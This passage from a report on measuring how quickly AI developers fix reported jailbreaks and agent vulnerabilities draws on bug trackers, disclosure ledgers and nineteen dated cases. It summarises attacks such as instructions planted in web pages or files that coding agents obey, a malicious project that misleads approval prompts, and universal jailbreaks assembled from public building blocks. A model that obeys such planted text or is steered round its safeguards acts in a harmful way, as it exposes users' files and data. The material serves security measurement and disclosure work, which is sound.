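The CVE catalogue is easy to download, but its purpose is to give each vulnerability a name, as Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security said at a forum on AI-assisted discovery that the CVE Program (2026) held in July. Participants also described backlogs in publishing records, which can make software companies look faster than they are. If a company always fixes bugs 60 days after the report, a fix seems to take 40 days from publication when the CVE record appears on day 20, but only 10 when a backlog delays the record until day 50. Few jailbreaks get a CVE number, and Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE entries related to machine learning.

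Bounty platforms are better placed to date each step. HackerOne handles vulnerability reports for Anthropic, and Bugcrowd handles them for OpenAI. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers make the reports public. Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty platform specifically for AI, accepts reports about any company's system and coordinates with the developers concerned, so it could use the same starting point to time fixes for all of them.

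The AI Incident Database collects cases reported in the news. It can show roughly when the harm happened, but journalists seldom follow up to find out when the developer fixed the cause.

Incident-reporting laws also create dated records. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives large developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These deadlines apply to the filing, so a developer can meet them without fixing anything. The thresholds are also high enough that a jailbreak a researcher reports before anyone gets hurt would rarely qualify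 under either law. California exempts the filings from public-records requests and plans to release only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027.

### What a closed issue means

Many AI coding tools and model libraries have a public issue tracker, usually on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone can report a problem there and see when someone closes the report. The trackers hold dates for thousands of cases, but a closed report may not mean that the problem was fixed.

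*Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (Haque, 2026) shows why this fails. The study examined 513 GitHub reports about problems such as unreadable colors and controls that screen readers can't find. These faults are in the programs around the models, but maintainers would close reports of model failures on the same trackers. The table's "completed" column gives the share of all reports that someone closed with that label.

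| Tool | Reports | Closed | Completed | Median days until a person closed it | Median days until a bot closed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 263 | 87% | 10% | 0.3 | 29.4 |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | 122 | 87% | 57% | 4.6 | 62.2 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 84% | 49% | 3.7 | 77.7 |
| OpenAI Codex | 71 | 34% | 23% | 24.8 | No bot closings |

Claude Code looks far more responsive than Codex if every closed report counts as fixed, but less responsive if only reports labeled "completed" count. The two measures differ mainly because bots closed 74% of all Claude Code reports. Haque warns that even a "completed" label doesn't establish that anyone fixed the problem.

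Haque suggests that the bots may be closing reports after inactivity. On a survival curve, such a rule would look like a burst of repairs around day 30, even though nobody had changed the code. Closings by people are also unreliable, because some people closed their own reports. A median of 0.3 days, or about seven hours, probably reflects duplicates and withdrawn reports more than quick fixes.

Maintainers can also close old reports in bulk. In December 2025, the maintainers of the code editor VS Code and their bots closed 5,951 issues in an end-of-year clean-up. An analyst should record such closings as endings without a fix, unless a retest shows that the problem is gone.

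Reopened issues cause a different error. *G-Issue* (2026), a study of ordinary software, defines the time to "solve" an issue as the time until developers close it, but notes that they later reopen some issues. If a developer closes an issue on day 5, reopens it on day 20 and closes it for good on day 90, the issue's main closing date is day 90. The earlier dates are in the event history, which an analyst has to download separately.

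Some researchers leave out open issues. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) used only closed reports to study bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, because these have enough discussion to confirm a defect. That is sensible for studying the causes of bugs, but anyone who reused the collection to measure fix times would miss every report that was still open.

An issue can also stay open because nobody maintains the project any more. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) followed 27 tools and classed 22 as inactive, meaning they had gone at least 180 days without a code change. Open reports in such projects resemble reports about a retired model, except that people can still download and use the tool.

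### How long AI projects take to resolve issues

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted issues in five open-source coding agents between March 2025 and February 2026. It studied the *harness*, the software that connects a language model to a programmer's files and tools. The median time to resolve an issue was 0.82 days for OpenCode, 6.21 days for Qwen Code and 10.84 days for Gemini CLI.

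By these medians, OpenCode resolved issues 13 times as fast as Gemini CLI. But the medians cover only closed issues, and OpenCode had closed just 54% of its 8,621 issues, compared with 82% of 9,951 for Gemini CLI. Only about 27% of all OpenCode's issues were closed within its median time. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that its maintainers deal quickly with the easiest problems and postpone the rest. Some of the open issues were also new, since users had opened 3,103 in January 2026, shortly before the study ended. Unlike the published medians, a Kaplan-Meier curve would account for open issues, whether postponed or new.

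A stricter approach counts an issue as resolved only if it links to a code change. *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight frameworks that let several AI agents work together. Of 10,813 closed issues, only 4,731 (44%) had a linked pull request. The share was 95% for AutoGen and 1% for SuperAGI, so it partly reflects how carefully each project links its records. The median resolution time ranged from less than a day to about two weeks.

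Code links won't help much with jailbreaks, because a developer can fix them without changing any public code. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that Claude Code's GitHub page contains issue reports but not the full program.

#### Separating the model from the software around it

Most of the problems on these trackers have little to do with a model's behavior. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) classified 705 failures that users of open-source language models reported. The program crashed in 61% of cases and froze in another 3%. Only 34% involved faulty output, and much of that would not break any policy. If crashes are quicker to fix than bad answers, an average over all the reports will understate how long model failures take to fix.

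Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *From Release to Adoption*, separated model-related issues from other issues by hand. They started with 28,575 GitHub projects that use ready-made AI models and narrowed these to 31 actively maintained programs with 8,373 issues. Two researchers independently labeled trial batches and refined their rules until they mostly agreed, and then one of them labeled the rest. They classed 840 issues as model-related. These took significantly longer to resolve than the others, particularly when they concerned improving performance or adding functionality.

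This is some evidence that problems with models take longer to resolve than ordinary bugs, but it doesn't provide a fix time for jailbreaks. The data end in July 2023, and the 840 issues include questions and feature requests. The programmers were also using models that other people had built, so they often had to work around a problem or switch models. One developer, for example, proposed replacing the language model BERT with a lighter tool because BERT was slowing the program down.

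*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) applies survival analysis to AI projects. It measures how long maintainers of open-source models take to install repaired versions of the software packages their models depend on. The study begins with 100 completed security changes in 52 models, so it appears to leave out maintainers who never updated. It also covers ordinary software bugs, though in programs that run AI models.

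### What a FLARE-AI report can record

Longpre and colleagues designed the FLARE-AI form after comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Among these, OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a project that tracks attacks on AI systems, has 53. Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, eight coordinate with other organizations, and nine allow reports to become public.

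Only one of the nearly 30 kinds of information in the comparison is a date, the day the failure happened or someone discovered it. Most of the forms identify the system only by the model's name, or leave the reporter to add details in free text. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know the version and whether the person used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. An analyst needs these details too, because a fix may reach the website before the programming interface. Only the CERT Coordination Center and Google ask whether the reporter has published the failure or is about to.

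FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions. The first two are whether the failure has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and the answers determine which questions come next. The third is about child sexual abuse material. If the answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing such evidence can be illegal. At the end, FLARE-AI produces a file that other organizations' computers can read. It suggests where to send the file, and the reporter decides.

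One possible recipient of failure reports is the CERT Coordination Center. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the reports go into VINCE, the center's existing platform for software vulnerabilities. Specialists review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers. The specialists can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. The main benefit for measuring fix times is that an independent organization would know when it received each report.

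The FLARE-AI file, which people fill in before the repair, has a creation date and the reporter's plans for publication, but no field for the date of a fix. The design lets recipients send the reporter status updates, and it supports a US government format in which a case can have the status "remediated". If recipients dated those updates, they would have most of the data a survival analysis needs. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports, so VINCE or another recipient would have to keep the full list, including reports that nobody answers.

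### Anthropic's ledger and the 12% figure

Anthropic's public ledger of vulnerabilities that Claude found in other people's software includes cases that are still open. The ledger listed 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. Before a report is sent, its entry shows only a hash and a date. Once the report is sent, the ledger adds the status, severity ratings and date of discovery. It adds the project's name and the type of bug when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, its hash and date remain visible.

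By then Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 629. The resulting 12% doesn't measure how fast maintainers fix bugs, because it mixes old reports with new ones. Even if maintainers kept working at the same speed, the figure would rise over time if Anthropic stopped reporting bugs and fall if it doubled its output.

The 5,087 reports also include some that may never need a patch. Outside security firms had checked 1,862 of them, and Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 to maintainers without that check, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers can also decide that a real bug isn't worth fixing. Maintainers may also have released patches that Anthropic doesn't know about.

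A rough fix rate is possible with the earlier figures of 1,596 reports and 97 patches on May 22. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic learned of 532 more patches. The number of open reports rose from about 1,500 to 4,460. If it rose steadily, about 2,980 were open on an average day:

532 / (2,980 × 164) ≈ 0.0011

Maintainers patched about 0.11% of the open reports per day. At that rate, they would patch about 9% of reports within 90 days. The true rate would be higher if most of the new reports were sent late in the period, because those reports would have been open for less time. The dates of individual reports and patches would remove this uncertainty.

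Publication dates can't replace patch dates. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the new 30-day disclosure deadline for serious bugs and a 45-day one for others will normally apply even if no patch exists, so some bugs will become public before anyone has fixed them. The policy doesn't generally cover failures that outsiders report to Anthropic.

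### Dating a jailbreak without revealing it

The same method would work for jailbreaks. A researcher writes the report, adds a long random string and calculates the hash of the whole text. Without the random string, someone might guess the contents of a short report and check the guess against the hash. The researcher sends the report and the string to the developer and publishes the hash. The developer publishes the same hash with the date of receipt, then adds the outcome and its date when the case ends.

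Readers could then see that a report waited 40 days for a fix. They could check the hash once the researcher published the report and the random string. For a jailbreak too dangerous to publish, a trusted auditor could check the hash privately.

Someone other than the developer needs to record when the hash first appeared, because the dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash went online. A researcher's hash also doesn't prove that the developer received the report or that the jailbreak worked. A matching entry from the developer would prove that it received the report. If the developer refused to publish one, a clearinghouse that had received the same report could confirm the date and test the jailbreak. The clearinghouse would also have to recognize duplicates, because two people who describe the same jailbreak in different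 words will produce completely different hashes.

### The smallest useful record

Eight fields per failure would be enough for most of the methods in the earlier sections. The example is invented.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 17 | Merges duplicates and links a failure to any later return |
| Developer and product | Company A, chatbot, version 3 | Gives each developer its own clock |
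| First report received | March 2 | Starts the clock |
| Severity on arrival | High | Allows a comparison of similar failures |
| Last check at which it still worked | March 16 | Gives the earliest possible date of a fix |
| End date | March 23 | Gives the latest possible date of a fix, or the date of another outcome |
| Outcome | Fixed | Separates fixes from refusals, retired models and open cases |
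| Test result | 3 successes in 1,000 tries | Shows whether the fix meets the stated threshold |

In this example, the fix took between 14 and 21 days. If the failure were still open, the outcome would be "open" and the end date would be the day of the last check.

The date of the first report, the end date and the outcome are enough to calculate a simple survival curve or the cumulative incidence of fixes. The case number prevents double counting, and the two check dates account for repairs made between tests. A list that includes old failures discovered late would need a ninth field for the date each case entered the record.

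Whoever keeps the record should create each row when the report arrives, so that unanswered reports stay in the data. The developer probably already has most of the dates in its internal systems, but not the test result, because someone has to run those 1,000 tries after the repair.

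## What the measure would show about AI developers

Researchers or companies have published the dates of both the report and its outcome for some failures of AI products. Nineteen such cases are enough to draw a rough survival curve, but too few to rank the companies.

### Nineteen dated cases

Several cases come from the Month of AI Bugs, a project by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In August 2025, his blog, Embrace the Red, described over two dozen vulnerabilities, mostly in coding agents, which are AI systems that can edit a programmer's files and run commands. In a typical case, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025) gives the report and fix dates for a flaw in Claude Code, which Anthropic fixed in 11 days, and for one in Amazon Q Developer, which Amazon's cloud division,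 AWS, fixed in 12.

The fastest fix followed a test of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI found an attack that could take control of the computer the agent was using and that worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the problem within one business day. SecurityWeek reports that in June 2026 OpenAI fixed another agent flaw in four days. OpenAI took at most two weeks to fix a third, which the security company Aurascape reported in August 2025.

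Other reports had no fix when the finder gave up waiting. Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* appeared more than 120 days after Rehberger warned Cognition about its coding agent Devin. Cognition had acknowledged the report within days but didn't answer questions about a fix. Cognition also owns Windsurf, another coding tool. Tenable (2025) told Windsurf in July 2025 that the tool could send a user's data to an outside website without asking the user. HiddenLayer (2025) reported what looks like the same weakness two weeks later, and published it in October after getting no reply. The table merges these two reports and measures time from the first.

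*GhostApproval*, from the security company Wiz, is the best case for comparing developers because it concerns one type of flaw in six coding assistants. A malicious project could make the assistant change a file elsewhere on the computer while the user approved what looked like a harmless edit. Wiz reported the flaw to all six developers within three weeks in early 2026.

| Product and finding | Reported | Outcome | Days |
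|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, CAISI | July 2025 | Fixed within one business day | 1 |
| OpenAI agent flaw, June 2026 | June 4, 2026 | Fixed June 8 | 4 |
| Claude Code, Rehberger | May 26, 2025 | Fixed June 6 | 11 |
| Amazon Q Developer, Rehberger | July 5, 2025 | Fixed July 17 | 12 |
| ChatGPT agent mode, Aurascape | August 4, 2025 | Fixed within two weeks | 14 at most |
| Claude Fable 5, Amazon | June 9 to 11, 2026 | Fixed July 1 | 20 to 22 |
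| GitHub Copilot, Rehberger | June 29, 2025 | Fixed August 12 | 44 |
| ChatGPT, Radware | June 18, 2025 | Fixed by September 3 | 77 |
| Amazon Q Developer, Wiz | March 5, 2026 | Fixed May 27 | 83 |
| Google Antigravity, Wiz | February 26, 2026 | Fixed May 22 | 85 |
| Cursor, Wiz | February 27, 2026 | Fixed June 5 | 98 |
| Claude Code, Wiz | February 14, 2026 | Refused February 15 | 1 |
| Comet, Brave | July 25, 2025 | Open on August 20 | 26 |
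| Windsurf, Tenable and HiddenLayer | July 15, 2025 | Open on October 17 | 94 |
| Devin, Rehberger | April 6, 2025 | Open at publication | Over 120 |
| Windsurf, Wiz | March 2, 2026 | Open on July 8 | 128 |
| Augment, Wiz | February 12, 2026 | Open on July 8 | 146 |
| Cursor, Mindgard | December 15, 2025 | Open at publication | Over 180 |
| Google's Gemini models, Rehberger | February 2024 | Open in December 2025 | Over 640 |

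Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability* gives the report date for Copilot, and It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* gives the one for the Mindgard case. Of the nineteen findings, only the one about Fable 5 is a jailbreak. Most of the others involve a model that obeys an attacker's text and a program that gives the model too much power, so the fix may have changed only the program.

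The table leaves out Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report to SpaceXAI, which received only an automated reply, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't describe any later test of the jailbreak. An analyst would have to censor the report on the day Barton-Cooper sent it, and a case censored on day 0 doesn't affect the curve.

### The curve and what it leaves out

The Aalen-Johansen estimator gives these shares for the nineteen cases, using 21 days for Fable 5 and the shortest possible wait for each open case:

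| Days after the report | Fixed | Refused | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| 30 | 32% | 5% | 63% |
| 90 | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| 120 | 61% | 5% | 33% |

Half of the failures had a fix by day 85. The median time to a fix for the eleven fixed cases alone is 21 days, so leaving out the reports that are still open would make the companies look four times as fast.

With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share fixed by day 90 runs from about 32% to 78%. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the six Wiz cases as unrelated.

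The choice of cases is a bigger problem, since each one is in the table only because somebody had a reason to publish its dates. Embrace the Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), the project's home page, states that one aim is to draw attention to unresponsive companies, which favors slow cases. Companies prefer to publicize fast ones. The OpenAI post that mentions the one-day fix also covers more than a dozen reports from the UK's AI Security Institute. It describes the repairs, which included product changes and new classifier training, but not how long any of them took.

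Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) has no fix dates either. Government testers found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking the single example. That probably took longer than a patch, so a table of fix times could rank the most thorough repair last.

#### Disputed dates

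Some entries in the table could reasonably be coded differently. Anthropic closed the Wiz report after a day, saying the problem was outside its threat model because users have to confirm that they trust a project before they open it. Wiz later noticed that newer versions of Claude Code warn users about the problem. Anthropic replied that it had added the warning on February 5, nine days before the report. But Wiz lists a later version than the one that added the warning as affected, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The case could count as a refusal, a fix on an unknown date, or a problem that Anthropic had already fixed.

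AWS released a fix for the Amazon Q flaw that Rehberger reported on July 17 but published no advisory until October 7. Someone who relied on advisories would record a fix time of 94 days instead of 12. AWS (2025) also lists a second group of risky commands that it blocked only in a later version, so the July fix probably didn't cover every variant.

The 44 days for Copilot partly reflect Microsoft's patch schedule, because Microsoft released the fix with its monthly security patches. The previous release was on July 8, only nine days after the report, so a fix that missed it was unlikely to come out before day 44, however fast the engineers worked. Microsoft also said that it was already tracking the problem, and Rehberger credits two other researchers with reporting it, so the clock should perhaps start earlier.

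### Old jailbreaks on current models

Developers can learn about published jailbreaks without a private report. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) describes tests of leading models against well-documented jailbreak techniques. Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of the attempts, while every Google model except Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted fewer than 50%, and the weakest resisted 27%.

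These results show that known methods can keep working for a long time, but they don't measure the time to fix. Each model was new to the test, and a single check shows only whether a jailbreak works on that day. Statisticians call such results *current-status data*. If the testers added the date when each technique became public, they could compare the share still working among techniques that are six months old, a year old and two years old. They would have to choose the techniques without checking which ones still work, or old jailbreaks would seem to last longer than they do.

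*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four flagship models in July 2026. The FAR.AI team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cybersecurity. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also put together 500 combinations, of which 385 were universal for Grok, 231 for Gemini and none for the other two.

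Timm and colleagues rewrote the public prompts before using them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wordings that circulate widely. If "fixed" means only that the reported wording no longer works, Google and SpaceXAI might have short fix times for the same methods that broke their models in these tests.

A fix in one area also may not carry over to others. The experts' combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

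A model that scores zero can still have universal jailbreaks, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, the UK's AI Security Institute had special access to GPT-5.6 before its release and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours.

### When the better developer looks slower

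A developer with strong safeguards will mostly receive reports of difficult attacks, because the easy ones don't work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says his team took about 30 minutes to break some companies' latest models and five hours to break others'. If jailbreaks that are hard to find are also hard to fix, a company with better safeguards may have longer fix times.

Suppose two developers each receive 100 reports, and someone counts the fixes after 30 days:

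| Developer | Easy reports fixed | Hard reports fixed | All reports fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 (90%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 45% |
| B | 72 of 90 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 75% |

Developer A did better on both kinds of report but looks much worse overall, because 90 of its 100 reports were hard. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. An analyst can correct for it by calculating the share of reports each developer would have fixed with the same mix of easy and hard ones. With an even mix, A would have fixed 65% and B 55%.

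A's lead is less secure than these percentages suggest. The two developers would have tied at 80% on easy reports if A had fixed one fewer, and at 40% on hard reports if B had fixed one more.

Before repairs begin, someone also has to decide which reports are hard, or any report that takes a long time to fix will end up in the hard group. The hours the finder needed to find the failure could serve as a rough guide to difficulty. Regression can adjust for several differences at once, but only those that somebody recorded.

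#### How many fixes a comparison needs

The standard formula for comparing two equal groups gives the total number of fixes needed:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)²

Here h is the ratio of the two fix rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The analyst needs about 191 fixes if one developer fixes failures at 1.5 times the other's rate, and about 66 if it fixes them at twice the rate.

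Reports that are still open don't count toward these totals. If 55% of reports end in a fix within 90 days, as in the nineteen cases, it takes about 350 reports to get 191 fixes. The required number of fixes is higher when they are split unequally between developers, rising from 191 to about 530 if one developer accounts for nine tenths of them. With only the eleven fixes in the table, a comparison could reliably detect only a difference of more than fivefold, even if the fixes were split equally between two companies.

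OpenAI and Cognition seem to differ by at least that much. OpenAI fixed all four of its failures within 77 days, while Cognition's three had each been open for at least 94 days when last reported. If the companies were equally fast, Cognition would have the three longest waits of the seven about 3% of the time (1 in 35). But the table's nine companies make 36 possible pairs, so a 3% coincidence in the most extreme pair is much less surprising. Also, one of OpenAI's four times comes from its own announcement, and one of Cognition's comes from a project that set out to expose slow companies.

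FAR.AI could build a much larger collection. Timm and colleagues gave the affected companies unredacted transcripts and plan to test new models as they appear. If FAR.AI sent each company all of its successful combinations on one day and kept retesting them, it would have hundreds of failures with known start dates. But all the combinations use the same 67 building blocks, so one new classifier might stop most of them at once. Three hundred fixes could then amount to only a few independent ones.

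#### One flaw at six companies

Comparing companies on the same failure avoids much of the problem that some reports are easier to fix than others. In the Wiz cases, the three companies that fixed the flaw took 83, 85 and 98 days, which are too close for a ranking by speed to be useful. All three times are near the 90 days that security researchers often allow before publication, though Wiz's timeline doesn't mention a deadline. The larger difference is between these companies and the three that refused the report or left it open.

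Even so, the six repairs were not equally difficult. Google's tool asked for permission but displayed a misleading file name, so it needed a more accurate message. Windsurf changed the file before the user could answer, and Augment didn't ask at all. Those two companies may have had to redesign how their tools ask for permission.

### Whether publicity speeds up repairs

There is good evidence from ordinary software that publicity speeds up patching. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated that companies released patches at nearly two and a half times the rate once a vulnerability was disclosed. For a company that patches 1% of its open vulnerabilities each day, a rate 2.5 times as high would cut the median wait from 69 days to about 27.

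Google Project Zero's experience also suggests that deadlines speed up fixes. In *A walk through Project Zero metrics*, published in 2022, the team counted 376 vulnerabilities that it had reported under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Companies had fixed 351 of them, or 93%, and refused to fix 14. The other 11 were still open. The average time to fix was 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Every company faced the deadline, so there is no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from better engineering.

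These results probably overstate the effect that publishing fix times would have on AI developers. Arora and colleagues measured the effect of making a vulnerability public, which gives attackers a chance to use it. Project Zero threatens to publish vulnerabilities when its deadline passes. A poor average in an annual table would embarrass a developer, but it wouldn't put customers in immediate danger.

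Deadlines are also harder to enforce for the worst jailbreaks. A responsible researcher can't threaten to publish a method for getting chemical weapons instructions out of a chatbot, and the developer knows this. A clearinghouse could still put some pressure on the developer by naming it and reporting that a critical jailbreak had been open for 60 days, without revealing how the jailbreak works.

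One of the Cursor cases shows that publicity can bring an explanation before a fix. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, HackerOne first closed the report as out of scope, then reopened it and reproduced the problem after Mindgard objected. Cursor then stopped answering. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* says that more than six months passed without a patch, and that Cursor gave a detailed response only after Mindgard published the flaw. Cursor conceded that it should have told Mindgard directly what it had decided. If it had decided not to fix the flaw, it did so without telling Mindgard, so the report stayed open on the public record.

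AI may also strengthen the case for short deadlines. In an April 2026 message on Openwall, a participant worried that companies train models on users' prompts. If so, a model that helped one person find a secret vulnerability might later help someone else find it. The participant asked whether shorter embargoes would reduce the risk, but didn't know how quickly information could spread this way. However, a shorter deadline also makes a developer more likely to block only the reported wording.

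Researchers could test the effect of publication if developers began publishing their fix times on different dates. They would compare each developer's fix rate before and after it started publishing with the rates of developers that hadn't started yet. Outsiders would need to retest failures throughout, because the developers' own figures wouldn't cover the period before publication. If half the fixes came from each group, researchers would need about 38 fixes to detect an effect as large as the one Arora and colleagues found, and more than 900 to detect a 20% improvement.

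### Better numbers without better repairs

A developer can also improve its published figures by refusing more reports. Suppose it would normally receive 100 reports, fix 60 within 90 days and leave 40 open. After it starts publishing, it refuses on arrival 25 of the reports it would have left open. If refused reports drop out of the count, the share fixed rises from 60% to 80%, although the developer has fixed the same 60 failures. The cumulative incidence of fixes would stay at 60% because it keeps refused reports in the count.

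Severity grades leave companies similar discretion. Wiz rates the flaw it reported as critical in Cursor and high in Amazon Q, and lists its severity in Claude Code as disputed. Rehberger says Anthropic closed an earlier report, about Claude's ability to operate a computer, as "informative" because the company's disclaimer already mentioned the risk. A warning may be reasonable, but it doesn't remove the danger. A company that reported fix times only for failures it had accepted as serious could leave out all such cases.

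Each of these shortcuts would show up in a second figure published with the fix times:

| Shortcut | Figure that improves | Figure that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking only the reported wording | Time to fix | Success rate of new wordings that the developer hasn't seen |
| Lowering the severity grade | Time to fix for serious failures | Survival curves based on an outsider's grades, and the number of grades the developer lowered |
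| Refusing reports that would take long | Share fixed, if refusals drop out | Cumulative incidence of refusals, with retests of the refused failures |
| Blocking harmless requests too | Time to fix and success rate on retests | Share of harmless requests blocked before and after the repair |

Publishing the second figure separately may not be enough, because many readers will look only at the median. A stricter rule would stop the clock only when a repair works against new wordings and keeps the increase in blocked harmless requests below a stated limit. Suppose a developer announces 50 fixes within 30 days, but new wordings still get past 20 of them and another 5 block too many harmless requests. Under the stricter rule, 25 of the fixes count, and the other 25 failures remain open on the developer's survival curve.

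The developer could defeat this rule too if it knew the test questions, by training its classifier on exactly those wordings and exempting those harmless requests. The tester therefore has to keep both sets secret and replace any questions that leak. Sending the prompts to the developer's servers reveals them to the developer, so it is safest to use some of them only once.
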